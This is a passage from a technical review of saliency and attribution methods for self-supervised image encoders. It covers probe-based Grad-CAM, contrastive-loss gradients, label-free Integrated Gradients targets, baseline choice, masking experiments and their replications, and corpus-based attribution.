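|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
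| Accuracy (%) | 95.32 | 94.83 | 94.68 | 89.17 | 85.85 | 82.55 |
| Faithfulness (low is better) | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Continuity (high) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Contrastivity (low) | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Complexity (low) | 6.81 | 6.39 | 6.71 | 10.20 | 9.70 | 10.07 |
| Pointing game (high) | – | – | – | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Share inside outline (high) | – | – | – | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

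The supervised contrastive encoders score best on faithfulness, continuity and complexity, although they classify slightly less accurately. The complexity score is an entropy, and a value of 6.81 corresponds to a heatmap spread evenly over about 900 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels, while 6.39 corresponds to one spread evenly over about 600.

Much of the difference in faithfulness may come from how the networks react to missing pixels. Eigen-CAM uses no class weights, yet its scores improve by nearly as much, from 0.36 to 0.26 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.18 to 0.13 on ImageNet-S50. Arrighi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, suggesting that contrastive networks cope better with damaged images, so that the test measures their heatmaps more reliably. The study doesn't report a baseline that deletes pixels in random order, which would show how far the output falls regardless of the heatmap.

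The paper calls the coherence results inconclusive because their spread is large, such as 0.84 ± 0.37 in the pointing game. But when each image scores 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, a mean of 0.84 always gives a standard deviation of 0.37. The figure seems to describe the variation between images, not the uncertainty of the average, which would be about 0.01 for 1,000 images. The triplet encoder's drop to 0.67 is therefore probably real, while 0.84 and 0.85 are a tie. The paper's closing paragraph still names coherence as one of the main benefits of contrastive training.

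The same procedure can be applied to an encoder trained without labels, but the scores from a supervised contrastive encoder do not carry over. Supervised contrastive training groups images by the same classes that the probe later has to separate. SimCLR pushes the embeddings of two different dogs apart, and its loss does not reward a feature for being shared by all dogs. A probe may then have to combine many channels to identify dogs, including some that also respond to grass or furniture.

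### Two probes on one encoder

A probe for "cat" and a probe for "animal" should give different heatmaps because they score different classes. In the two-map example, the cat weights (1, −1) give (8, 0, 0, 0), and the animal weights (1, 1) give (8, 4, 2, 6). It is more troubling that two probes can agree on every prediction and still give different heatmaps for the same class.

The softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding one vector to the weights of every class shifts all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, adding (0, 2) to the cat weights (1, −1) and the dog weights (−1, 1) changes the scores for the embedding (2, 3) from −1 and 1 to 5 and 7, and the probability of "dog" stays at 88%. But the cat weights are now (1, 1), so the cat heatmap changes from (8, 0, 0, 0) to (8, 4, 2, 6) and covers the dog as well.

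Gairola, Böhle and colleagues demonstrate the effect with layer-wise relevance propagation in *How to Probe* (2025). They join images of different classes into a grid and measure how much of the positive attribution for one class falls on that class's image. Two equivalent probes scored 65.7% and 11.9%. Cross-entropy training can't distinguish between such probes because their loss is identical.

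Their remedy is to train the probe with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and so penalises a shift shared by all classes. With relevance propagation on frozen ResNet-50 encoders, this raised the grid score from 52% to 92% for DINO, from 48% to 66% for BYOL, and from 50% to 80% for MoCo v2, a contrastive method that compares each image with a long queue of stored embeddings. The probe's loss mattered more than the choice of self-supervised method. For Grad-CAM, however, the improvement was consistent only on B-cos networks, whose layers are designed to make their computations easier to summarise, and not on an ordinary ResNet-50.

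Another remedy follows from the algebra. Grad-CAM normally takes the class score before the softmax. If the target is the logarithm of the class probability instead, its gradient with respect to the embedding is

$$w^c - \sum_k P_k\,w^k,$$

where $w^k$ is the weight vector of class k and $P_k$ its probability. The probabilities sum to 1, so a vector added to every class cancels. Both probes in the example then give a cat heatmap proportional to (8, 0, 0, 0).

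The size of the probe also affects the attributions. When Gairola and colleagues replaced the linear probe on DINO with a three-layer B-cos network, the grid score for Integrated Gradients rose from 70% to 89%, while accuracy rose only from 70.6% to 73.1%. Conventional three-layer probes, however, lowered the grid score on ImageNet.

Gairola and colleagues still maintain that a linear probe's heatmap reflects the encoder, because the probe can only take a weighted sum of the encoder's features. This is partly right, since the encoder limits which heatmaps are possible, but the probe's weights determine which of them is produced. In the example, no linear probe can highlight the bottom left without highlighting the top right twice as strongly, because only the second feature map is active in those two places, where its values are 2 and 4.

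### When the task is known

That dependence is acceptable if the probe is the classifier that people will actually use. Suppose a wildlife survey sorts its photographs with a frozen encoder and a linear layer for "cat" and "dog". A heatmap that ignored the linear layer's weights would leave out part of the reason a photograph was labelled "dog". A probe is therefore a better choice here than any of the label-free weightings, provided that the heatmap uses the survey's own linear layer and not a newly trained one. Equivalent probes are still a problem, because two classifiers that sort every photograph identically can produce different cat heatmaps. Binary cross-entropy or the log-probability target is therefore worth using even in this case.

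The encoder also has to stay frozen for the heatmap to describe it. Seyfi, Banitalebi-Dehkordi and Zhang (2022), in *Spatial Cross-Attention Improves Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, use heatmaps of fine-tuned classifiers to examine self-supervised networks. In their VOC experiments, they fine-tuned the encoder too, but only for ten epochs so that the original weights would not change drastically. A heatmap made afterwards still describes the altered network.

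An image search has no classifier. A probe trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes could still produce a heatmap for every photograph, but the heatmap would explain class scores that the search never computes.

### Differentiating the contrastive loss

The training loss needs no labels. In a contrastive method, it compares one crop of an image with a second crop of the same image and with crops of other images. Leaving out the projection head and the scaling to unit length, write v for the first embedding, u for the second, and $z_i$ for all the candidates, u among them. The loss is

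$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{\exp(v\cdot u/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp(v\cdot z_i/\tau)},$$

where τ is a constant called the temperature. Its negative gradient with respect to v is

$$-\nabla_v\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(u - \sum_i \pi_i z_i\Big),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the softmax weight of candidate i. This has the same form as the gradient of a log-probability. The second crop has taken the place of the class weights, and the other images have taken the place of the competing classes.

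*Learning Common Rationale to Improve Self-Supervised Representation for Fine-Grained Visual Recognition Problems* (Shu, van den Hengel and Liu, 2023) uses this loss to make heatmaps for MoCo v2. It multiplies gradients by activations at each position of the last feature maps, sums over the channels and applies a ReLU. *PP-SSL* (2024) takes the gradient with respect to the input pixels and multiplies it by the pixel values. It calls the result Grad-CAM, although the method uses no feature maps.

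Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Learning Discriminative Features from Synthesized Data for Self-Supervised Fine-Grained Visual Recognition*, stop at the embedding. Fine-grained recognition means telling apart similar categories, such as species of birds, and they wanted to find the coordinates that help with this. They compare an unaltered image with an altered copy and score coordinate i as

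$$\eta_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial v_i}\,v_i\Big).$$

For a ResNet-50, Wang and colleagues' method produces a list of 2,048 scores, one per channel, rather than a heatmap. If the encoder uses global average pooling, this method and Grad-CAM add up the same quantities, which are the activation times the gradient for each channel at each position. Grad-CAM sums them over channels, which gives one value per position. Wang and colleagues' score for a channel, before the ReLU, is the sum over all positions. It can show that coordinate 1,207 matters for the comparison, but not where in the picture the feature is.

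The loss falls as the match improves, so features that help have negative values of gradient times activation, and the ReLU sets them to zero unless the sign is reversed first. The formulas in Shu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues lack the minus sign, although both papers describe high values as marking what helps. This may be only a notational slip, but anyone who implements the method should check the sign.

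Wang and colleagues use the scores for training. They add the most noise to the coordinates with the lowest scores, turn the original and noisy embeddings back into images with a decoder, and train the encoder to match the two. On photographs of 200 bird species, this raised linear-probe accuracy from 63.98% to 66.04%. Choosing coordinates by low variance over the dataset instead, which requires no gradient, gave 65.91%. They report no run with randomly chosen coordinates, so the gain is weak evidence that the scores identify the important coordinates.

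### Dependence on the batch and the transformations

Bouayed and colleagues object that heatmaps from a contrastive loss depend heavily on the batch size and the transformations that produce the crops, and that the gradients are unstable. They therefore left Grad-CAM out of their tests on self-supervised encoders. They didn't measure the effect, but the two-map example shows how large it can be.

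Suppose both crops have the embedding (2, 3) and the batch contains one other image, with the embedding (1, 4). The channel weights are then proportional to (2, 3) − (1, 4) = (1, −1), and the heatmap highlights the cat, (8, 0, 0, 0). If the other image has the embedding (3, 2) instead, the weights are proportional to (−1, 1) and the heatmap highlights the dog, (0, 4, 2, 6). The photograph and the encoder are the same in both cases, but the heatmap changes because it shows what distinguishes the photograph from the other image in the batch.

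Changing the crop can do the same. If the other image's embedding is still (1, 4), but the second crop cuts away much of the cat and its embedding becomes (1, 5), the weights become proportional to (0, 1). The heatmap then switches from the cat to the dog.

The batch problem is more serious for some methods than others. A SimCLR-style loss with a batch of 128 images compares each crop with 254 crops of other images and gives most of the weight to the most similar ones. Shu and colleagues' version of MoCo v2 has a queue of 65,536 embeddings, so the batch size matters much less, though the contents of the queue still matter. SimSiam uses no other images. All three methods depend on the transformations.

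Averaging the heatmaps over many batches and crops should remove much of the random variation, but it can't remove the dependence on which kinds of transformation someone chose. Shu and colleagues do something similar to averaging when they train a small extra layer to predict the heatmaps from the feature maps. The layer is too simple to reproduce every heatmap, so it tends to keep the patterns that recur across images. Using its predictions as weights when pooling the feature maps raised retrieval accuracy on the bird photographs by 6.97 points, to 49.69%.

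### What the loss's heatmap is good for

A heatmap computed from the training loss shows which parts of the input the network used to solve one training comparison. The gradients pass through the projection head, which most users discard, so the heatmap is a poor guide to what the retained embedding contains. It is a reasonable tool for finding out what an encoder learns from its task.

*CASTing Your Model* (Selvaraju, Desai and colleagues, 2020) uses only the similarity between two crops as the target, so other images do not contribute to the gradient. In one example, the network matched two crops of a dog by the surrounding grass, which is a good clue for matching crops of the same photograph.

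They then trained the encoder to make such heatmaps agree with automatic estimates of where the objects were. Classification on VOC rose from 66.9 to 73.1 mean average precision, compared with 69.3 when they only chose better crops. Changing the heatmaps evidently changed the features, which is more direct evidence that the two are connected than a heatmap's overlap with an outlined object. The extra supervision might have helped even if the heatmaps were only roughly right, so the result doesn't establish how accurate any single heatmap is.

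## Integrated Gradients with the embedding as its own target

Crabbé and van der Schaar use the input's own embedding as the weights, so their method needs only the encoder and the input. A linear probe also needs labels, and most contrastive losses also need other images. Grad-FAM weights feature maps in much the same way, but Crabbé and van der Schaar's method works for any input feature, such as a pixel or a moment in a heartbeat recording, and with any linear attribution method, including Integrated Gradients.

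They start from a proposal about ordinary classifiers. Let $a_i(f_j, x)$ be the attribution of feature i when the target is $f_j$, the probability of class j. Users normally explain the most probable class and ignore the rest. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest adding up the attributions for all classes, each weighted by its probability:

$$b_i(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\,a_i(f_j, x).$$

If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.99, the result is almost the same as the dog heatmap. If it gives "dog" 0.6 and "wolf" 0.4, both classes contribute.

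Calculating this one class at a time would take 1,000 heatmaps for an ImageNet classifier. With a linear attribution method, one heatmap is enough if the target is $\sum_j f_j(x)\,f_j(\tilde x)$. Here x is the image to explain, which stays fixed, and $\tilde x$ is whatever input the method feeds to the network.

### The label-free target

For an encoder, Crabbé and van der Schaar keep this formula and replace the class probabilities with the coordinates of the embedding. The target becomes the inner product of two embeddings:

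$$g_x(\tilde x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} f_d(x)\,f_d(\tilde x) = f(x)\cdot f(\tilde x).$$

With Integrated Gradients, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the embedding f(x) once and store it as a list of constants.
2. Choose a baseline input x′ and a number of points on the straight line from x′ to x.
3. At each point $\tilde x$, compute $f(\tilde x)$, take its inner product with the stored embedding, and differentiate the result with respect to $\tilde x$.
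4. Average the gradients and multiply each feature's average by $x_i - x'_i$.

As a formula, this is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \sum_{d=1}^{D} f_d(x)\,\frac{\partial f_d\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

The stored embedding has to stay constant during differentiation. If it also varied with the input, the target would be the squared length of $f(\tilde x)$, and the weights would change along the path. At the image itself, the gradient of the inner product gives Grad-FAM's channel weights up to a scale factor.

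Crabbé and van der Schaar justify the weights by how activation functions behave. A neuron whose ReLU outputs zero is inactive and gets no weight, while a strongly active neuron gets a large one. This argument suits the pooled ResNet-18 features in one of their test models. It suits their encoder for handwritten digits less well, because that encoder ends in a linear layer, where coordinates can be negative and zero doesn't mean inactive. The weights can be justified geometrically in both cases, because the target measures how far an input's embedding extends in the direction of f(x).

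### Why the attributions add up

Completeness carries over in two lines. Integrated Gradients satisfies it for any suitable scalar target, so the attributions sum to the change in $g_x$ between baseline and input:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = g_x(x) - g_x(x') = \lVert f(x)\rVert^2 - f(x)\cdot f(x').$$

If the baseline's embedding is zero, the attributions divide the squared length of f(x) among the input features. Otherwise, they add up to that squared length minus the inner product of f(x) and the baseline's embedding. Crabbé and van der Schaar call this inner product a constant, but with Integrated Gradients it depends on f(x) and so varies between images. Two images with embeddings of equal length can therefore have different totals.

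The total can even be negative. If the image's embedding is (2, 1) and the black baseline's is (3, 0), the attributions sum to 5 − 6 = −1. Most of the heatmap could then be negative, although the target compares the image's embedding with itself.

The proof needs the gradient to exist at almost every point on the path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that networks with ReLU or maximum functions may not have a continuous gradient everywhere. Crossing a kink at a single point doesn't affect the integral, but the integral is undefined if the path runs along a kink. For example, the function max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient where its two inputs are equal, which is true at every point on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so software has to divide the credit between the inputs by some convention.

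### An encoder that stops responding

A small encoder with two inputs and two coordinates shows what the path adds:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \big(2\min(x_1, 1),\; x_2\big).$$

The first coordinate grows with x₁ until x₁ reaches 1, then stays at 2. At the input (2, 1) the embedding is (2, 1), and at the baseline (0, 0) it is (0, 0). With the stored embedding (2, 1) as weights, the target is

$$g(\tilde x) = 4\min(\tilde x_1, 1) + \tilde x_2.$$

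The plain gradient at the input is (0, 1). A small change in x₁ no longer has any effect, so x₁ gets no credit, even though it produced the larger coordinate of the embedding.

Along the path from (0, 0) to (2, 1), x₁ reaches 1 at the halfway point. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 4 before that point and 0 after it, so its average is 2. Since x₁ moves a distance of 2, its attribution is 4. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 1 throughout, and x₂ moves a distance of 1, so its attribution is 1. The Integrated Gradients are therefore (4, 1), which sum to 5, the squared length of (2, 1).

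### One matrix behind the linear choices

Integrated Gradients can also run separately on every coordinate of an embedding. The results form a matrix M with one row per coordinate and one column per input feature:

$$M_{di} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_d\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

The integral is the Jacobian averaged along the path. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) call it an integrated Jacobian in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*. Multiplying each column by the corresponding feature's change from the baseline gives M. By completeness, row d of M sums to $f_d(x) - f_d(x')$.

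In the example, the Jacobian has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) on the first half of the path and rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) on the second half, so its average has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The features change by 2 and 1, so M has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1).

Every linear substitute for a class score multiplies these same rows by weights and adds them:

| Weights | Source of the weights | Attributions for (x₁, x₂) | After a quarter turn of the embedding |
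|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | A linear classifier | (2, −1) | (2, −1), if the classifier's weights turn too |
| (1, 1) | Equal weighting | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| (2, 1) | The embedding f(x) | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |

(Dividing the equal weights by D, as in the mean coordinate, would halve the attributions without changing their ratio.)

M therefore contains all the information about how the encoder processes the input, and the weights only determine which part of it reaches the heatmap. As with the mean coordinate, a single heatmap doesn't require the separate rows. For a ResNet-50 embedding and 50 points, computing every row would take 102,400 backward passes instead of 50. The full matrix is worth computing only to compare many weightings or combine the rows non-linearly.

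In *MEDALLION*, Jung, He and colleagues (2026) use a non-linear combination to explain two-dimensional plots made with t-SNE, a method that places similar data points close together. t-SNE doesn't provide a function that maps new inputs to positions, so they train a neural encoder to reproduce the positions. They then apply Integrated Gradients to both coordinates and add the absolute values of the results, which is equivalent to summing the absolute values in each column of M.

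This prevents coordinates from cancelling, and the results look sensible. In a plot of immune cells from tumours, the ten highest-scoring genes for B cells included CD79B and MS4A1, two major markers of that cell type. But the sum of absolute values depends on the orientation of the axes. Suppose one gene has the column (1, 1) and another has (1.2, 0), which gives scores of 2 and 1.2. Rotating the plot by 45 degrees changes the scores to about 1.41 and 1.70, which reverses the ranking. The loss that t-SNE minimises depends only on distances between points, so neither orientation is more correct. The Euclidean lengths of the columns are about 1.41 and 1.2 in both orientations.

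### Rotation, and what the inner product still misses

The earlier quarter turn changes (a, b) to (−b, a), so the small encoder becomes (−x₂, 2 min(x₁, 1)) and the stored embedding becomes (−1, 2). The target is again $4\min(\tilde x_1, 1) + \tilde x_2$. This holds for any rotation or reflection R, because

$$Rf(x)\cdot Rf(\tilde x) = f(x)^{T}R^{T}R\,f(\tilde x) = f(x)\cdot f(\tilde x).$$

The target has the same value for every input, so no attribution method that depends only on the target's values can produce a different heatmap. Crabbé and van der Schaar give this as a reason for choosing an inner product.

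Adding a constant to every embedding does change the attributions. If the second coordinate of every embedding rises by 3, the distances between embeddings stay the same, but the stored embedding becomes (2, 4) and the attributions change from (4, 1) to (4, 4). With equal weighting, an added constant has no effect because it disappears on differentiation, but rotating the embeddings changes the attributions.

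Subtracting the baseline's embedding makes the target immune to both changes. The weights become $f(x) - f(x')$, and the attributions sum to

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert^2,$$

which is never negative. Möller and colleagues shift embeddings in this way so that their reference input always has an embedding of zero. Crabbé and van der Schaar use the unshifted embedding.

The shift would also account for changes that the unshifted target leaves out. Suppose the baseline has the embedding (5, 0) and the image has (0, 3). The unshifted target gives the first coordinate a weight of zero, even though it fell from 5 to 0. The shifted weights are (−5, 3), so the features that lowered that coordinate get credit. However, the heatmap depends more heavily on the baseline, because it explains a difference from one particular input.

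Neither version detects every change. A feature with the column (1, −2) in M contributes a change that is the same length as the embedding (2, 1) but at right angles to it, so its attribution is 2·1 + 1·(−2) = 0. Any single set of weights measures movement in only one direction, and an embedding with many dimensions can move in many others.

### Choosing a baseline

A classifier should give the baseline a score near zero, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) also specifies. For the label-free target, f(x)·f(x′) should likewise be near zero, which depends on the image as well as the baseline. Pooled ReLU features are never negative, so this inner product is exactly zero only if the two embeddings share no active channel, which is unlikely with hundreds or thousands of channels.

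The baseline also determines which features can receive credit. A feature with the same value in the baseline and the input always gets zero attribution, because the formula multiplies its gradient by $x_i - x'_i$. In the small example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 1) changes the attributions from (4, 1) to (4, 0). With a black baseline, no black pixel can receive credit, even if the encoder recognises an animal by its black stripes.

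Crabbé and van der Schaar chose a different baseline for each kind of data:

- For MNIST, a collection of 28×28 pictures of handwritten digits, they used a black image. The background of these pictures is black too, so only the strokes can receive credit.
- For ECG5000, a set of recorded heartbeats with 140 time steps each, they used the average normal heartbeat. Their test set contained only abnormal heartbeats, so the attributions describe a departure from a normal one.
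- For CIFAR-10, which has 32×32 colour photographs, they used a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. The blurred copy keeps the broad colours and layout, so the attributions mostly concern finer detail.

These are sensible choices, but they measure different things. Crabbé and van der Schaar used the attribution library Captum. In the library's paper, *Captum*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) advise users to choose a baseline carefully and list black, white and the average of the two as common choices for image classifiers. If the user supplies no baseline, Captum's *Integrated Gradients* routine uses zeros. This can be misleading for photographs. For many ImageNet networks, the data loader subtracts the average colour from the pixel values, so an input of zeros is a uniform grey-brown picture instead of a black one.

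The attributions also depend on the path. Any smooth path from the baseline to the input preserves completeness, but paths other than the straight line may treat two interchangeable features differently. For a coordinate equal to x₁x₂, a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each feature 0.5, while changing x₁ first and then x₂ gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1. The path doesn't affect the attributions for the saturating encoder because each of its coordinates depends on only one feature.

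### Cosine similarity along a path

The cosine similarity $\cos(f(x), f(\tilde x))$ does not work as a target for Grad-FAM because its gradient at the image itself is always zero. Integrated Gradients can still use it because the gradient is usually nonzero elsewhere on the path.

With the baseline (0, 1), the saturating encoder's embedding moves from (0, 1) to (2, 1) over the first half of the path and then stays there. The cosine rises from 0.447 to 1. Only x₁ changes, so x₁ receives the whole increase of 0.553. The cosine's derivative with respect to x₁ is about 1.79 at the baseline and falls to zero by the halfway point.

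This approach fails with the baseline (0, 0) because the baseline's embedding has no direction, so its cosine similarity to anything is undefined. Setting the undefined value to 0 doesn't solve the problem. Just after the path leaves the baseline, the embedding is a tiny multiple of (4, 1), and its cosine with (2, 1) is already 0.976. The gradients miss this jump because it happens at a single point, so the attributions sum to only 0.024.

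With more integration steps, the attribution of x₁ becomes ever more negative and that of x₂ ever larger, while their total remains close to 0.024. This happens because the integrand near the baseline is about −0.051/t for x₁ and 0.051/t for x₂. These terms cancel in the sum, but neither has a finite integral from t = 0. Möller and colleagues avoid the problem by using the inner product when they shift the reference embedding to zero.

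A real encoder rarely maps a black image to exactly zero, so the cosine is usually defined. But unlike the inner product, the cosine is sensitive to small changes near the start of the path when the baseline's embedding is very short. These changes can swing the embedding's direction and produce large contributions of opposite sign.

### How many steps the integral needs

Suppose we approximate the integral with five points on the path from (0, 0) to (2, 1), at t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 4 at two of these points and 0 at the other three, so its average is 1.6 instead of 2. The attributions are then (3.2, 1), which sum to 4.2.

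By completeness, the attributions should sum to 5, so the gap between their actual sum and 5 reveals the error. Captum can report this gap along with the attributions. A small gap is necessary for accuracy but doesn't guarantee it, because errors in different features can cancel. The gap is easier to interpret as a fraction of the target's total change, because the squared length of an embedding has no standard scale.

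The number of steps needed varies widely between networks. Captum uses 50 by default. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) compared attributions for the classifier AlexNet with a 300-step reference and found 128 steps sufficient. Möller and colleagues needed far more for some sentence encoders. In one transformer, attributions to the ninth layer had an average error of 0.005 with 50 steps, while the seventh layer needed 1,000 steps to reach 0.002. At still earlier layers, the error had not begun to converge after 2,500 steps. Another transformer of the same depth had an error of only 0.01 at its input with 2,500 steps. These errors combine two averaged Jacobians, one for each sentence, but the variation is still a reason to check the default on a new encoder.

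The formula in Crabbé and van der Schaar's appendix mistakenly starts the path at the input instead of the baseline, and a reader could easily copy this misprint into code. In the small example, the path would run from (2, 1) to (4, 2), where the embedding's first coordinate is constant, so the attributions would be (0, 1) instead of (4, 1). The misprint didn't affect their experiments, which used Captum's routine.

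### The masking experiments

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested whether the features with high attributions really affect the embedding. They used three encoders trained without labels:

- a convolutional network with a four-coordinate embedding, trained to remove noise from MNIST digits
- a recurrent network with a 64-coordinate embedding, trained to reconstruct normal heartbeats from ECG5000
- a ResNet-18 with a 512-coordinate embedding, trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10

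For each test input, they replaced the M features with the highest attributions by their baseline values and measured the Euclidean distance between the old and new embeddings. A good method should produce a large distance after only a few replacements. Besides Integrated Gradients, they tested the plain gradient and Gradient Shap, which averages gradients at random, slightly noisy points between baseline and input. They used the label-free target for all three methods and compared the results with replacing random features.

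The paper presents the results as curves, without a table of numbers. The distance rose steeply for the first few features and more slowly afterwards. Every method moved the embedding further than random replacement did, and Integrated Gradients moved it furthest on all three encoders.

The masking test is easier on MNIST than it sounds, because most of a digit picture is already black and replacing random pixels with black usually changes nothing. A method that picked the brightest pixels would also beat random replacement. The plain gradient is at a disadvantage because it can give a high value to a black pixel that would affect the embedding if it were brighter, whereas Integrated Gradients with a black baseline always gives black pixels a value of zero. More generally, the test replaces pixels with the same baseline values that Integrated Gradients uses, which favours Integrated Gradients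 over methods without a baseline.

In *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models"*, Pariza, Pal and colleagues (2023) also masked MNIST digits for several variational autoencoders. For one of them, the average shift was 28.35 whether they replaced half of the pixels or all of them, presumably because the first half included all the bright pixels. Replacing the top 5% of pixels produced a shift of only 0.58, and replacing the top 20% produced a shift of 15.96, so the steep initial rise isn't universal.

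Crabbé and van der Schaar also removed the most important pixels from the MNIST images and trained new autoencoders on the altered data. The test loss rose more than when they removed random pixels. Retraining addresses the objection that a network may behave unusually on altered images it wasn't trained on, but random removal is still a weak baseline because many of the removed pixels are already black.

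### What the replications found

The SimCLR result is the most relevant to self-supervised image encoders but also the least secure. Pariza and colleagues reproduced the MNIST and ECG5000 results, but they could not reproduce the advantage over random pixels on CIFAR-10. Langezaal, Belleman and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, obtained CIFAR-10 curves of a different shape, although Integrated Gradients and Gradient Shap still beat random replacement. The abstract of another replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models"*, describes the original results as reproducible.

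Crabbé and van der Schaar told both teams that differences in SimCLR's weights might explain the discrepancy. That is plausible, but if a method's advantage disappears when someone retrains the same kind of encoder, the method needs testing on more than one trained encoder. The comparison may also be unstable. Scattering blurred pixels over a sharp photograph creates a speckled image unlike anything in the training data, so even replacing pixels at random might move the embedding a long way.

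Pariza and colleagues extended the test to other data. The method worked on an autoencoder for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64×64 photographs. On Cora, a network of 2,708 academic papers linked by citations, it did no better than choosing papers at random. They suggest that gradients work poorly there because a citation is either present or absent.

They also tried using a copy of the MNIST digit with inverted brightness as the baseline. None of the original patterns remained, and they concluded that a baseline should not depend on the input. That conclusion is too broad, because the blurred photographs in the CIFAR-10 experiment also depend on the input. An inverted digit is a bad baseline because people can still read it.

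### Comparing encoders trained on different tasks

The label-free target doesn't depend on the embedding's axes, so it can be used to compare encoders whose coordinates don't correspond. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained three autoencoders on MNIST, one to reconstruct digits, one to remove noise and one to fill in missing pixels. They also trained a classifier and used its second-to-last layer as the embedding. They then made Gradient Shap heatmaps for the same test digits and calculated the correlation between the heatmaps for each pair of encoders.

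The correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.44. Pairs that included the classifier scored between 0.32 and 0.44, much like the others, so training with labels did not make its heatmaps unusually different. Both replications found similar values. When Langezaal and colleagues replaced Gradient Shap with Integrated Gradients and added one more autoencoder to the comparison, the average correlation was 0.41 rather than 0.38.

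Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that encoders trained on different tasks are not interchangeable. The correlations are consistent with this, but the table has no figure for two encoders trained on the *same* task from different random starting weights. If such pairs also correlated at about 0.4, the differences would come from ordinary variation in training. Langezaal and colleagues take the higher correlation and shorter running time of Integrated Gradients as a sign that it is the better method. But a method that highlighted the centre of every digit would also produce very high correlations, so agreement between heatmaps of different encoders doesn't measure accuracy.

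### When the coordinates have meanings

The inner product mixes all the coordinates, which could lose information if each had its own meaning. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this with disentangled variational autoencoders. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a few random coordinates and reconstructs the image from them. The disentangled kind has an extra penalty, with strength set by β, that encourages each coordinate to follow a single factor, such as the position or size of a shape.

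They trained two types of VAE, β-VAE and TC-VAE, with β set to 1, 5 and 10. The encoders output three coordinates for MNIST and six for dSprites, a collection of simple shapes with known position, size and rotation. For this experiment they made a separate Gradient Shap heatmap for each coordinate. If stronger disentanglement makes the coordinates respond to different parts of the image, the correlation between their heatmaps should fall as β rises.

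As β increased, the similarity of the heatmaps hardly fell on MNIST (rank correlation −0.15) and rose on dSprites (0.43). This is because an encoder can compute both the position and the size of a square from its edges, so two coordinates with quite different meanings can depend on the same pixels.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also used entropy to measure how evenly each pixel's attribution was spread over the coordinates. The entropy fell as β rose, with rank correlations of −0.56 on MNIST and −0.76 on dSprites, so fewer coordinates shared each pixel. This shows some specialisation, but the entropy remained close to its maximum, which means that most pixels affected several coordinates.

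These results are less stable than the masking results on MNIST. The paper describes 20 training runs per setting, but Langezaal and colleagues found that the published code performs only five. Their five runs produced noticeably different distributions with wide uncertainty, although the correlation did not generally fall with β. When Pariza and colleagues added a training penalty that makes neighbouring pixels have similar attributions, the correlation between MNIST heatmaps clearly fell as β rose. The original finding therefore applies to the standard training losses, not to disentangled encoders in general.

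Crabbé and van der Schaar infer that adding the coordinates together loses no interpretable information, but their evidence doesn't support such a broad claim. Two coordinates can represent different facts about a square, such as its position and its size, even if their heatmaps cover the same edges. If a user knows which coordinate represents size, that coordinate is a better target for explaining size than the inner product, just as a class score is a better target for explaining a class. The inner product is most useful when the coordinates have no known meanings, as in SimCLR's embedding.

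## Path integrals for pairs of inputs and reference sets

Crabbé and van der Schaar's target compares an image with itself, so its heatmap describes the embedding in general. People who use embeddings often have narrower questions, such as why a photo search ranked one picture above another, or which parts of a photograph make it resemble pictures of dogs. Other images can make these questions precise without a class score. The target of Integrated Gradients can include these images, or the method can integrate over two inputs at once and divide their similarity among pairs of features.

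### Similarity to one set of images and not another

COCOA, from Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, uses two sets of images. The corpus C shows what the user wants to ask about, such as dogs, and the foil F provides a contrast, such as cats or random photographs. The target is the average cosine similarity to the corpus minus the average cosine similarity to the foil:

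$$\gamma(\tilde x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\cos\big(f(\tilde x), f(c)\big) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{z\in F}\cos\big(f(\tilde x), f(z)\big).$$

Every cosine contains the same vector $f(\tilde x)$, so the target is also a single inner product:

$$\gamma(\tilde x) = \frac{f(\tilde x)}{\lVert f(\tilde x)\rVert}\cdot q, \qquad q = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{f(c)}{\lVert f(c)\rVert} - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{z\in F}\frac{f(z)}{\lVert f(z)\rVert}.$$

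The vector q points from the foil's average direction to the corpus's average direction and replaces the class weights. It is computed once. At each point on the path, Integrated Gradients scales the embedding to unit length, takes its inner product with q, which we call γ, and differentiates γ with respect to the input. By completeness, the attributions sum to $\gamma(x) - \gamma(x')$. Any other attribution method that accepts a scalar target can use γ in the same way.

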